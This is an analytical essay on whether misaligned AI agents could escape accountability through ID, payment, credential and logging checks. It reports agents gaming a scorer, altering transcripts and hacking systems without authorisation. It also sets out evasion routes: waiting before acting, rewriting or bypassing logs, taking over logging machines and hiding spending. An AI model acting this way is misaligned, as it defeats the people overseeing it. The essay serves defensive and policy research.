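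Eichholtzer also rated how well existing public systems can answer the questions a government service should ask before letting an agent act. National ID systems are strong at confirming the identity of the person who approves an action. Existing systems can only partly show on whose behalf the agent is acting. Proof that someone is authorised to represent a company is weak and often rests on administrative records alone. Eichholtzer gave the rating "to be built" to systems for confirming that a particular action is within the agent's authority.

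These are one official's judgements about government services, and a private payment system may do better. The father who wanted a car seat gave his agent a credential with a £150 limit, which a shop could check. But banks use the same ID systems and company registers, so the weak rating for companies affects banks too. A company account is probably more useful to a misaligned agent than a personal one, because large computing bills look normal on it.

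Some countries have part of the solution. Finland's Suomi.fi service lets other online services check in real time whether one person may act for another person or an organisation. Eichholtzer wants a record of every grant of authority to an agent, showing who gave it, what it permits, how long it lasts and whether the agent can pass it on. With such a record, a bank could refuse a payment outside the agent's authority even if the agent had a valid ID.

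### Spam sellers and their banks

Human offenders have had to get past payment checks for decades, and the sellers behind spam email are among the best studied. In the 2011 study *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace.

Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They visited millions of the pages and traced the sites that sold drugs, software and imitation luxury goods to 45 sales programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, using cards from a specialist issuer that could identify the seller's bank. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and only 13 banks acted for the sellers. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised, weighted by the amount of spam.

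A seller who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar, and new servers were cheap and plentiful, but opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks. The team kept ordering for four more months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that was new to the study. The 95% is a share of advertising, not revenue, and it assumes that all of a programme's sites used the same bank. The purchases supported that assumption with two exceptions.

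Brand owners soon began to put pressure on the banks. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the card network passes a complaint to the seller's bank, which can contest it or stop the sales, and otherwise faces escalating fines. McCoy and colleagues placed 676 orders with 40 programmes to track the effects, and 429 of the orders succeeded. In nearly all cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

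The results depended on how persistent the complainant was. One software maker pursued every new account that sellers of counterfeit software opened, and most of that trade collapsed. Drug sellers faced less systematic pressure and mostly survived. For 33 of 48 accounts that had drawn complaints across both trades, the seller's next successful sale went through a different bank. For another 10 (21%), there were no more successful sales, only slightly more than the 18% among accounts without complaints.

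Moving was expensive, since a seller could lose over $1 million in held-back revenue. Sellers also began to turn away customers who might be investigators, which drove away real ones. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Banks recorded close to 90% of the drug sales under the correct category in 2010, but nearer 30% in the last two months of the study. McCoy (2016) reported that payment companies serving such sellers were by then sharing blacklists to block investigators' test purchases. Disrupting payments hurt sellers a lot, but it took constant work.

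### How little laundered money anyone recovers

The record on money laundering is much less encouraging. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seize and freeze much less than 1% of illicit money flows worldwide (UN News, *New UN report says criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009*, 2011). Europol put the share in the European Union at 2.2% between 2010 and 2014, with only 1.1% finally confiscated (Irish Examiner, *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*). The confiscation rate doesn't seem to have improved much since then, with a more recent figure of less than 2% (Agence Europe, *European ministers make better recovery of criminal assets a priority*).

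These percentages are rough, because nobody knows how much criminals earn. They also measure only what the authorities recover, not the accounts that banks refuse to open or the crimes that people decide not to attempt. Still, they suggest that an offender who gets money into the system usually keeps it. *How to Count AIs* argues that courts can confiscate wealth that an agent acquires openly. Courts would probably have far less success with wealth that it hides.

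Identity checks at account opening don't always work either. FATF reports that criminals in one jurisdiction combined details from stolen documents with their own, used the resulting identities to open bank accounts, and got past facial recognition. It gives no count of attempts or successes, so the case shows that people can defeat these checks but not how often they do.

The spam sellers were easier to disrupt than launderers because they had to accept card payments from thousands of strangers, any of whom might be an investigator, whereas launderers choose whom they deal with. An agent that sold services to the public by card would be about as exposed as the spam sellers, but one that received money from a few clients and paid one cloud company would be harder to find.

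### Where an agent is better or worse placed

An agent's main advantage over a money launderer is that it needs very little money. The $720 a month that keeps one copy running is about what a part-time job might pay, so a bank that looks for unusual sums has no reason to notice it. An agent also has no fear of prison and can apply for many accounts at once.

An agent's disadvantages are more basic. A human offender usually has a real name, a face and a passport, and can open an ordinary account before doing anything wrong. An agent has to borrow or invent all of these. It also can't carry cash, which people can use to pay without a bank. And it is less able to wait if its money is frozen. A human fraudster can stay with family for a month, but a copy of the agent that can't pay for its server stops running unless another copy has money elsewhere.

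A human accomplice could make up for most of this. FATF describes a scheme in which AI agents help recruit and manage account holders, then launder millions of dollars a month through hundreds of their accounts. It says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases, but doesn't say whether this one does. The scheme is an example of misuse, since the agents work for criminals. Such account holders would be just as useful to a misaligned agent, but the bank could identify them and the police could question them. Any of them could also keep the money, and the agent would have little legal recourse.

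### When the check names the wrong person

An agent doesn't need its own account if it can use somebody else's. A login check establishes only that the user has the right password or key. If an agent has stolen the key, the check succeeds and the log records the key's owner. Later measures then apply to the owner: the spending limit is the owner's, a freeze locks the owner out, and a court that asks who used the account gets the owner's name.

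AI agents can already help steal credentials on a large scale. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that Google's threat researchers saw a presumed attacker use an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. A person directed that campaign, but a misaligned agent with the same abilities would not need human direction.

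The same article describes Spain's first official notification of a data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent logged in to an application, where it could change personal data and open invoices. The article presents this as an agent going rogue, but its account does not rule out that a person sent the agent.

A stolen credential tends to stay useful for longer if nobody is watching the account. A pensioner will probably notice payments she did not make, and her bank can then block the login. A company may not notice that an old software key is in use again, particularly if several programs share the key and each team assumes another team is using it.

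### Credentials that expire or can't be copied

The usual remedy is to make stolen credentials less useful. Like NIST, Eichholtzer wants agents to have their own temporary credentials and never use a citizen's login.

If a key is valid for a year and leaks at a random moment during that year, a thief can use it for six months on average. If the key is valid for only an hour, the average falls to 30 minutes, and anyone who finds it in an old file can't use it. The credentials of 14 users that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset in July 2026 would probably have been useless if they had expired this quickly.

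Short-lived credentials do less against an intruder already inside a company's systems, because it can collect new ones as the old ones expire. A program also has to prove its identity each time it requests a new credential, so an intruder can try to steal whatever the program uses as proof. Software can also do a lot in 30 minutes. William Zhang, another World Bank specialist, warned at the webinar that an authenticated agent can wipe a database or move large sums before anyone notices.

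Narrow permissions limit the damage in a different way. A thief who stole the father's credential could spend at most £150, on a single purchase, and would need 1,000 such credentials to spend £150,000. But some jobs need wide permissions. An agent that manages a company's computing has to be able to rent servers, which a misaligned agent would want to do.

A credential can also be bound to hardware. A chip in a phone or server creates a secret key and uses it to sign requests, but never releases it. Some passkeys, the password replacement promoted by an industry group called the FIDO Alliance, work this way. An agent that copied every file on the machine still could not log in from another one.

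The protection is weaker while the intruder controls the machine, because it may be able to make the chip sign requests. That access ends when somebody takes the machine offline. Many services also have to let people back in after they lose a phone, and a thief who can pass the recovery check doesn't need the chip.

None of these measures addresses an agent that misuses credentials its owner gave it. NIST's tenets deal with this case by separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. According to Biometric Update, this separation is meant to work together with minimal access and rules that give the same answer every time. A payment system built this way would refuse to let the father's agent buy a second car seat, whatever reasons it gave, but would still allow a harmful payment within the limits he had set.

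## Whether the first misaligned agents will be too weak to evade

A capable enough agent could probably get past most checks on computing, money and credentials. Defenders of IDs and logs reply that the first misaligned agents will not be that capable. These agents might use a stolen credential that its owner has already cancelled, discuss their plans where a monitor can read them, or run out of money. Even an imperfect system would catch some of them. Each time it did, people would learn how misaligned agents behave and have time to fix the system's gaps before more capable agents arrive.

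Suppose a system catches only one attempt in five. If ten weak agents make one attempt each, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The system misses eight of the ten on average, but that is tolerable as long as weak agents do little damage, because one catch is enough to alert people to the problem.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025 when it assessed whether its model Opus 4 could escape and operate on its own, or set up a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. According to METR's review, one claim Anthropic thought counted against all such risks was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. Anthropic would have to check this claim again for every new model.

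### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that capability grows gradually, so that for a while agents misbehave but are not good at evading detection. It also assumes that weak agents act during this period instead of waiting until they are stronger, and that people respond to the misbehavior they catch.

Some early writers on AI risk doubted that there would be such a period. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, associates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom with the view that by the time people have evidence of a dangerous AI, it is already too late. The essay argues that this now seems less likely, partly because AI capabilities have turned out to be uneven. A model can be very good at finding software flaws but poor at guessing what a bank clerk will find odd, and its weaker skills may expose it.

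AI capabilities can grow gradually and still grow fast. Governments and companies can learn a great deal from clumsy misaligned agents over 20 years, but if the clumsy period lasts only eight months, many governments and companies will not have finished drafting their rules by the time it ends.

### Why an agent might wait

An agent that expects people to catch it has a reason to behave well until its chances improve. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of success today and a 60% chance next year, and that it, or a successor with the same aims, has a 50% chance of still running next year. Waiting gives it a 30% chance overall, three times its chance today. But if the chance of still running is only 10%, waiting gives it a 6% chance, and it does better to act today.

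When developers retrain or replace a model, the new version may not share the old one's aims. Frequent replacement therefore gives a misaligned agent less reason to wait, and may lead some agents to act early, which the early-weakness argument depends on.

Waiting is difficult because the agent needs a goal that outlasts its current task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good test score, which would have been worthless to them a year later. An agent that waits must also secretly preserve its plan, either as a tendency in the model's weights or in notes that a reviewer might find.

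The agent must also judge its own chances of success accurately. If it is overconfident, it will act too soon. It can't easily practise either, since a practice run might expose it.

Other copies of the agent have to wait too. If a million copies are running and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of acting early on a given day, an average of about ten will do so daily. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so if one sees a reason to wait, most of the others probably will too. But they receive different tasks and information, so some may still act early, and even one that does could lead investigators to the rest.

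Much depends on whether agents become good at deceiving people and judging their own chances of success before they can do catastrophic harm. If they do, the first serious attempt could succeed even if capability grows smoothly. One reply is that smooth growth implies a period when some agents overestimate their abilities. This reply is good when many different agents are running, but much weaker for a single model that only a few people use.

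### What the tests found

In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested seven leading models for the abilities an agent would need to spread by itself. The tests, called *RepliBench*, covered obtaining a model's weights, running copies on new machines, acquiring money, and gaining and keeping access to computing power. The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 families.

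Every model failed the simulated know-your-customer check, and models struggled to set up lasting deployments. These weaknesses would have made early agents easier to catch, especially since a real bank might notice ten failed applications. But AISI expected later models to do substantially better on the identity check. It also saw models refuse tasks after noticing they were in a simulation, so the scores may have understated what the models could do.

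At the end of 2025, AISI still saw early signs of evasion abilities only in tightly controlled experiments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling every eight months.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts.

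METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had strong security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, failed every time.

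The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- AISI disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials.
- AISI had turned off one group of built-in Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
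- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are still too clumsy for long, difficult work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. In 2025 Anthropic could still cite agents' unreliability beyond tens of minutes as a reason for reassurance, although the two durations come from different kinds of task.

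The result also surprised AISI, which had spent five months on the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This doesn't prove that capability jumped. Steady improvement can look sudden on a pass-or-fail test, because a model that gets nine-tenths of the way through scores the same as one that gets nowhere. But attacks on real networks also tend to either succeed or fail, so defenders might get as little warning of a model's improvement as AISI did.

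### Breaking in and staying hidden

Zero Energy measured how well a model can break into a network. An agent would also have to stay hidden, perhaps for months, to escape accountability for long. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

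An intruder usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, and can try something else if it hasn't. An agent in hiding gets much less feedback. Someone may notice it and watch it for days before cutting it off, and until then it would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The agent is also more likely to be noticed the longer it operates. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of noticing it on any given day. An intrusion that takes 15 hours will probably go unnoticed, but the agent has only about a 16% chance of going unnoticed for 180 days. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it must keep the daily risk below about 0.4%.

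Skill at intrusion still helps with hiding, because an agent with administrator control may be able to change what a network records or who receives its alerts. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which could help an agent learn how defenders watch for it. The Zero Energy result therefore makes long-term hiding more plausible, although the test did not measure it.

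One set of tests suggests that AI models' hacking skills can improve faster than their ability to evade detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evasion. This is good news for defenders, but the tests compare only two models, and short challenges can't show whether an agent would keep evading detection for months.

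An agent has also gone unnoticed for weeks in a real system. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the agency responsible for the site on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The agent was trying to finish a research task, and nothing in the published account suggests it was trying to stay hidden. An agent can remain undetected for nearly two months because nobody is looking, so early agents may not need much skill to evade detection.

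Investigators can count only the incidents they find. If they find 20, the true number might be 22 or 200, depending on whether they catch 90% of incidents or 10%. They are also more likely to find careless agents than careful ones, which makes misaligned agents as a group look clumsier than they are. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), Transluce, an independent research lab, traced similar agent activity back to 6 March 2026 and found weaker evidence from November 2025, but acknowledged that its evidence was incomplete.

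Two independent searches could give a rough estimate of the total number of incidents. If one team finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the total is probably about 60. However, both teams would tend to miss the best-hidden agents, so the estimate would be too low. A better approach is for testers to act as a misaligned agent, because they know how many attempts they made. An AISI team tests the internal monitors of leading AI companies this way.

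### How fast standards are moving

Models first beat AISI's small test network in April 2026 and had beaten its hardest one by December, about eight months later. NIST took about as long to get from its concept paper in February to its ten design tenets in October. It has not yet published the final product, a practice guide with example systems and instructions for building them, and Biometric Update gives no date for it.

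By April, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI capabilities from eight months to four, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it quadrupled while NIST was turning its paper into tenets. It would grow another eightfold if the guide took another year, and companies would then need time to put the guide into practice.

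The comparison is a little unfair to NIST, because organisations don't have to wait for its guide before giving each agent its own credentials or reading the logs. Haigh similarly said that the tools and standards for defending networks already exist, and that organisations now have to adopt them more urgently.

Another deadline is when open-weight models catch up with today's closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills will be available between January and April 2027. People will be able to download it and run it where its developer can't monitor it.

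### Whether people respond to warnings

The July attack suggests that people can respond poorly to warnings, since OpenAI's staff had traced strange behaviour to the right test two weeks earlier and let it continue. OpenAI responded more strongly after the attack. Besides the wider monitoring, its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra included an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model, according to OpenAI's safety overview. These changes would help most against agents that are still weak enough for a monitor to catch.

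Governments have been slower. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that no company had yet been punished for failing to contain its agents. It also reports that President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give UK testers their latest models until US laboratories had tested them. The UK has since regained access, but the episode shows that a government can also interrupt the testing that produces warnings.

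*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues against counting on small disasters to win people over to AI safety. Judging by 2026, this seems right for legislation. Companies can act faster, but only once they learn of an incident. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a post written soon after the July attack, says it was lucky that anyone discovered the attack, and calls for mandatory logging of untested models so that companies can catch incidents immediately.

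### Whether July was the last clear warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the July attack at OpenAI, thinks it might be the last such warning. The newsletter Platformer quotes her describing the agents' "multiple ambitious R&D workstreams" for fooling the automated scorer. She thinks they could easily have put the same effort into fooling people.

In August, Cotra predicted that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company. Such a deployment could bring in newer, more capable models and use them to weaken the company's monitoring. She also worries that companies could hide the problems they find without fixing them. Outsiders might then see nothing comparable to the July attack until it was too late to act.

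But warnings have continued. On 28 July agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI test, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The Australian case became public in September. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.

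These cases don't refute Cotra. Some of them, including the Australian one, happened before the July attack and only came to light later. OpenAI also judged that none of the activity it had found was as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Her six months run until February 2027.

The strongest reply to her is that, as long as training also produces reckless agents that chase scores or data, those agents will keep setting off alerts and drawing investigators into the systems where a patient deployment is hiding. That deployment would have to stay hidden through every search, including later ones by people with better tools. This makes a long period with no warning signs unlikely, even if no single incident is as clear as July's. But the alerts help only if investigators treat a small incident as a reason to search widely, as OpenAI did after July.

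## What a tamper-evident log reveals and what it misses

A wide search depends on the records it covers, and a misaligned agent may have changed them, as some agents in the July attack did to parts of their transcripts. NIST's tenets therefore call for tamper-evident logs. But tamper-evidence protects only a log's integrity, meaning nobody has changed an entry since it entered the log. An investigator also needs completeness, meaning every action has an entry, and truth, meaning the entries describe what happened.

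Suppose the father's agent orders six car seats instead of one. If the log records six and somebody later changes the number to one, the log has lost its integrity. If the order never enters the log, the log is incomplete. If the agent writes "one seat" while ordering six, every action has an entry and nobody has altered the log, but the log is false.

### How a hash chain exposes a deletion

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can find two pieces of data that share one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the formula as

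Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is entry number i, Cᵢ is the hash stored with it, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

If somebody deletes entry three and its hash from a five-entry log, an auditor checking the log will compute H(C₂ ‖ X₄) for the entry that now follows entry two. The result won't match the stored C₄, because C₄ was computed from C₃. The auditor will know that something is wrong between entries two and four, but not what entry three contained.

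This works only if the person who deleted the entry left the later hashes alone. The hash function is public, so somebody who controls the whole log can compute new values for C₄ and C₅ and produce a valid chain of four entries. Nothing inside the log would reveal the deletion, but if an outsider had kept a copy of the original C₅, the last hash of the new chain would not match it. The copy is usually 32 bytes long, and the outsider needs no access to the entries. With the same copy, the outsider can also detect that somebody has cut entries off the end of the log, which leaves the rest of the chain valid.

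An outside copy of a log's latest hash protects only the entries that came before it. Suppose the log's operator sends out the hash every hour, and an agent takes over the logging machine at 10:50. The agent can rewrite the entries from the last 50 minutes without contradicting the 10:00 copy.

In their 1998 paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey closed this gap with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine uses the current key to compute a code for the entry, derives the next key from it and destroys the old one. A separate trusted machine has the first key, so it can work out all the others and check every code. An agent that takes over the logging machine at 10:50 finds only the current key and can't work out the earlier keys from it. The agent can still delete earlier entries, but it can't forge replacements, and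 the trusted machine will discover the deletion when the two machines next connect.

Entries after 10:50 are unprotected because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Kelsey warned in a 2006 mailing-list message, quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which a keyed hash chain exposed all 500 attempts to tamper with short logs, including 100 removals of the middle entry. The tamperer in that test did not have the key, but an agent with administrator control of the logging machine might well have it.

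### Finding one entry among a million

Hash chains are slow to check because, to prove that an old entry belongs to the log, the operator has to send an auditor everything between that entry and a hash the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

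To prove that one entry is in a log of eight, the operator supplies three hashes: those of the entry's neighbour, the neighbouring pair and the other group of four. The auditor combines these with the entry and checks that the result equals the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one entry among a million (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced proofs of about 3,100 bytes, where a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average.

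The tree also makes it easy to show that an operator has only added entries to a log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. An auditor who kept the old root needs one more hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues want browsers eventually to refuse unlogged certificates, which would force the companies that issue certificates to log them. A bank could similarly refuse an agent's payment request unless it comes with a signed receipt from a log. The log would then cover every payment the agent makes through that bank, whether or not the agent cooperates.

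A dishonest operator can still show different versions of a log to different readers, and each version would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues concede that users must therefore trust the operator, though readers can discover the difference by comparing the roots they received.

Readers also have to carry out the checks. As Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." Random checks can be enough to catch somebody who tampers often. If 300 entries have been altered and auditors check a random 1% of the log, the chance that they miss all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, but if only one entry has been altered, the chance that they miss it is 99%.

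### Twelve missing entries

Suppose an agent is required to act through a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The gateway issues a numbered token for each action and has issued 1,000. If the log contains 988 entries, 12 are missing, and the token numbers show which ones. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a crash, but an investigator knows where to look. If the agent also took an action without using the gateway, no token was issued for it, so the count of missing entries would still be 12.

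A tamper-evident log cannot reveal an action that the agent never logged, and no improvement in cryptography can fix this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two authorised emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unauthorised email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, and every signature and hash is valid in both, so an auditor who reads only the agent's log can never properly conclude that all its emails were authorised.

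The auditor needs to compare the agent's log with a second record that the agent doesn't write. The auditor has to look for actions missing from the agent's log, and also for logged actions missing from the second record, since those may never have happened.

Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log for March is signed and passes every check, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. Comparing the two records reveals the gap but not who sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account. If the agent had its own credential, the firm could tell whether the agent sent it.

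For another email in the same case, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the user in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions, which a different team runs, has no permission on record. If the server's records are complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim for the whole of March. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email to a permission. Using logs to show that an agent has behaved well is therefore much harder than catching it breaking a rule, for which investigators need only one good outside record.

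Designers of agent logs differ in how openly they admit this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log that guarantees the integrity of recorded events, and it states that completeness is not a goal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls its records "complete by construction", which can be true only of decisions that pass through the architecture.

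### When an intact log is false

A second record can also expose entries that were false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually write the record of what the agent did. The researchers examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

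Researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness, which recorded the messages to and from the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record exposed all 28 falsehoods.

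In a harder test, with the rules fixed before any of the records existed, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of its 28 runs in that test, a widely used harness called SWE-agent rejected at least one request from the model and recorded neither the request nor the rejection.

Reading the record carefully was a poor substitute for a tamper-evident log. The best of three AI models noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. Human readers, by majority vote, noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The models' error rates matter because companies increasingly ask AI models to read agents' records.

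The researchers also gave a model access to the rules and the ledger and had it try 100 times to add a false passage that the comparison would miss. It succeeded 35 times. After a one-line repair, all 50 attempts in a second round failed, although the repaired version also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness. This is encouraging, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and the model was allowed to edit only the record. The method assumes that nothing under investigation can write to the ledger, and agents that can take over a hardened network might attack the ledger itself.

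### Whether evasion leaves an absence

An agent could also try to keep its actions out of both records. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, a June 2026 paper by Mishra and Sharad of the software company Splunk, claims that such "evasion leaves a detectable absence".

The paper mainly addresses a different problem. If a user gives an agent two jobs at once, ordinary logs may show every file it read and every message it sent without showing which job each action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad prove that nobody can always work this out afterwards. Their gateway therefore labels each action as it happens with the job, agent and user.

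Investigators can look for evasion by checking the log against a list of tools that should pass through the gateway. If a listed tool produces no records while the agent is working, they can ask why. The strength of this evidence depends on how often honest agents use the tool. If honest agents skip the email tool on 40% of jobs, a job with no email records is very weak evidence of evasion, but if every job has to end with an email, one job without a record is enough to start an inquiry.

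But an evasive agent could do all its usual work through the gateway and take one extra action elsewhere. Every tool would still produce its usual records, so the gateway's log would look normal. Mishra and Sharad admit that the gateway gives no direct signal of actions outside its coverage, and they leave it to others to force agents to go through the gateway. If a company's network blocks every other route, an agent has to break through the block, which may set off an alarm. But the agents in OpenAI's test environment got online even though it was also meant to block other routes.

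The experiments don't test the claim about evasion. Mishra and Sharad simulated 100,000 agents and ran a small deployment that produced about 70,000 events. They measured how well their labels sorted actions into jobs and how much work the gateway added. The labels sorted actions perfectly, but only those that went through the gateway. In the simulation, 5% of actions bypassed it, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone could have detected them.

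Their adversary is also a human insider, such as an employee who misuses an agent, and they assume that nobody has compromised the gateway. An employee may not know how to get around the gateway. The claim is therefore reasonable for a company that forces all its agents through one gateway and knows what to expect from them, but it doesn't hold for evasion in general.

### Harm that no single agent seems to cause

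Even with a good record of every action, investigators may struggle to say which agent caused the harm. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a design published in August, plan for agents that expect an investigation. They consider three kinds of adversary:

- an outside attacker who manipulates agents through the text they read
- an agent that knows people are watching it and will later reconstruct what it did
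- a recorder that controls part of the logging system and can leave out, reorder or invent entries

A capable misaligned agent would be the second kind, and would also become the third if it took over a logging machine.

The design places witnesses outside the agents. A witness is a program that records what passes a certain point and keeps its signing key in protected hardware. Witnesses cover model calls, tool use, messages between agents, changes to stored memory and handoffs of work to other agents. Each witness numbers its entries, so a missing number raises an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives. The witnesses record an agent's explanation of its own behaviour, but investigators may not treat it as evidence of what caused the harm.

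Sardianos and colleagues are most concerned about what they call attribution laundering, in which agents spread a harmful act among themselves so that none looks decisive. Suppose any one of three agents could send a fraudulent payment, and each is ready to do so if the others don't. Courts often ask whether the harm would still have happened without a particular party's act. Here the answer is yes for each agent, so none seems to be the cause.

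The proposed remedy is to replay the events with some agents removed. Let v(S) be the amount by which removing a set of agents S reduces the chance of harm, and let A be the set of all the agents. The measure is

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

where the sum adds up the effects of removing each agent a on its own. In the payment example, removing one agent changes nothing and removing all three prevents the harm, so ρ is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If each agent instead performs a step that the fraud can't do without, removing any one prevents it, and ρ is (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. A value near 1 tells investigators that the agents caused the harm as a group, so they shouldn't clear each agent separately.

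This would help most when the agents belong to different people. If one company runs all three, a victim can sue that company without knowing which agent was decisive. A high value doesn't prove that the agents intended to hide anything, because companies often run interchangeable agents so that work continues when one fails. The replay may also be impossible with a commercial model, since its provider can change it without notice.

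Nobody has tested the design. Sardianos and colleagues describe it as "an architecture, not a system" and say they don't know whether it would be affordable at normal workloads. They also concede that an action outside the five witnessed points leaves no gap in the numbering. The design is useful mainly as a list of what investigators would need. It sets a suitably high standard for blaming a named person or company, requiring independent witnesses controlled by separate organisations.

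### Who has to write, hold and read the log

A log can reliably record an uncooperative agent only if it is kept by someone whose service the agent needs and whose systems the agent can't control. A model provider can log every request from an agent that uses its model, and a bank can log every payment. An agent that runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no such provider, so investigators have to rely on the people and services it deals with, who may not notice that it has no ID.

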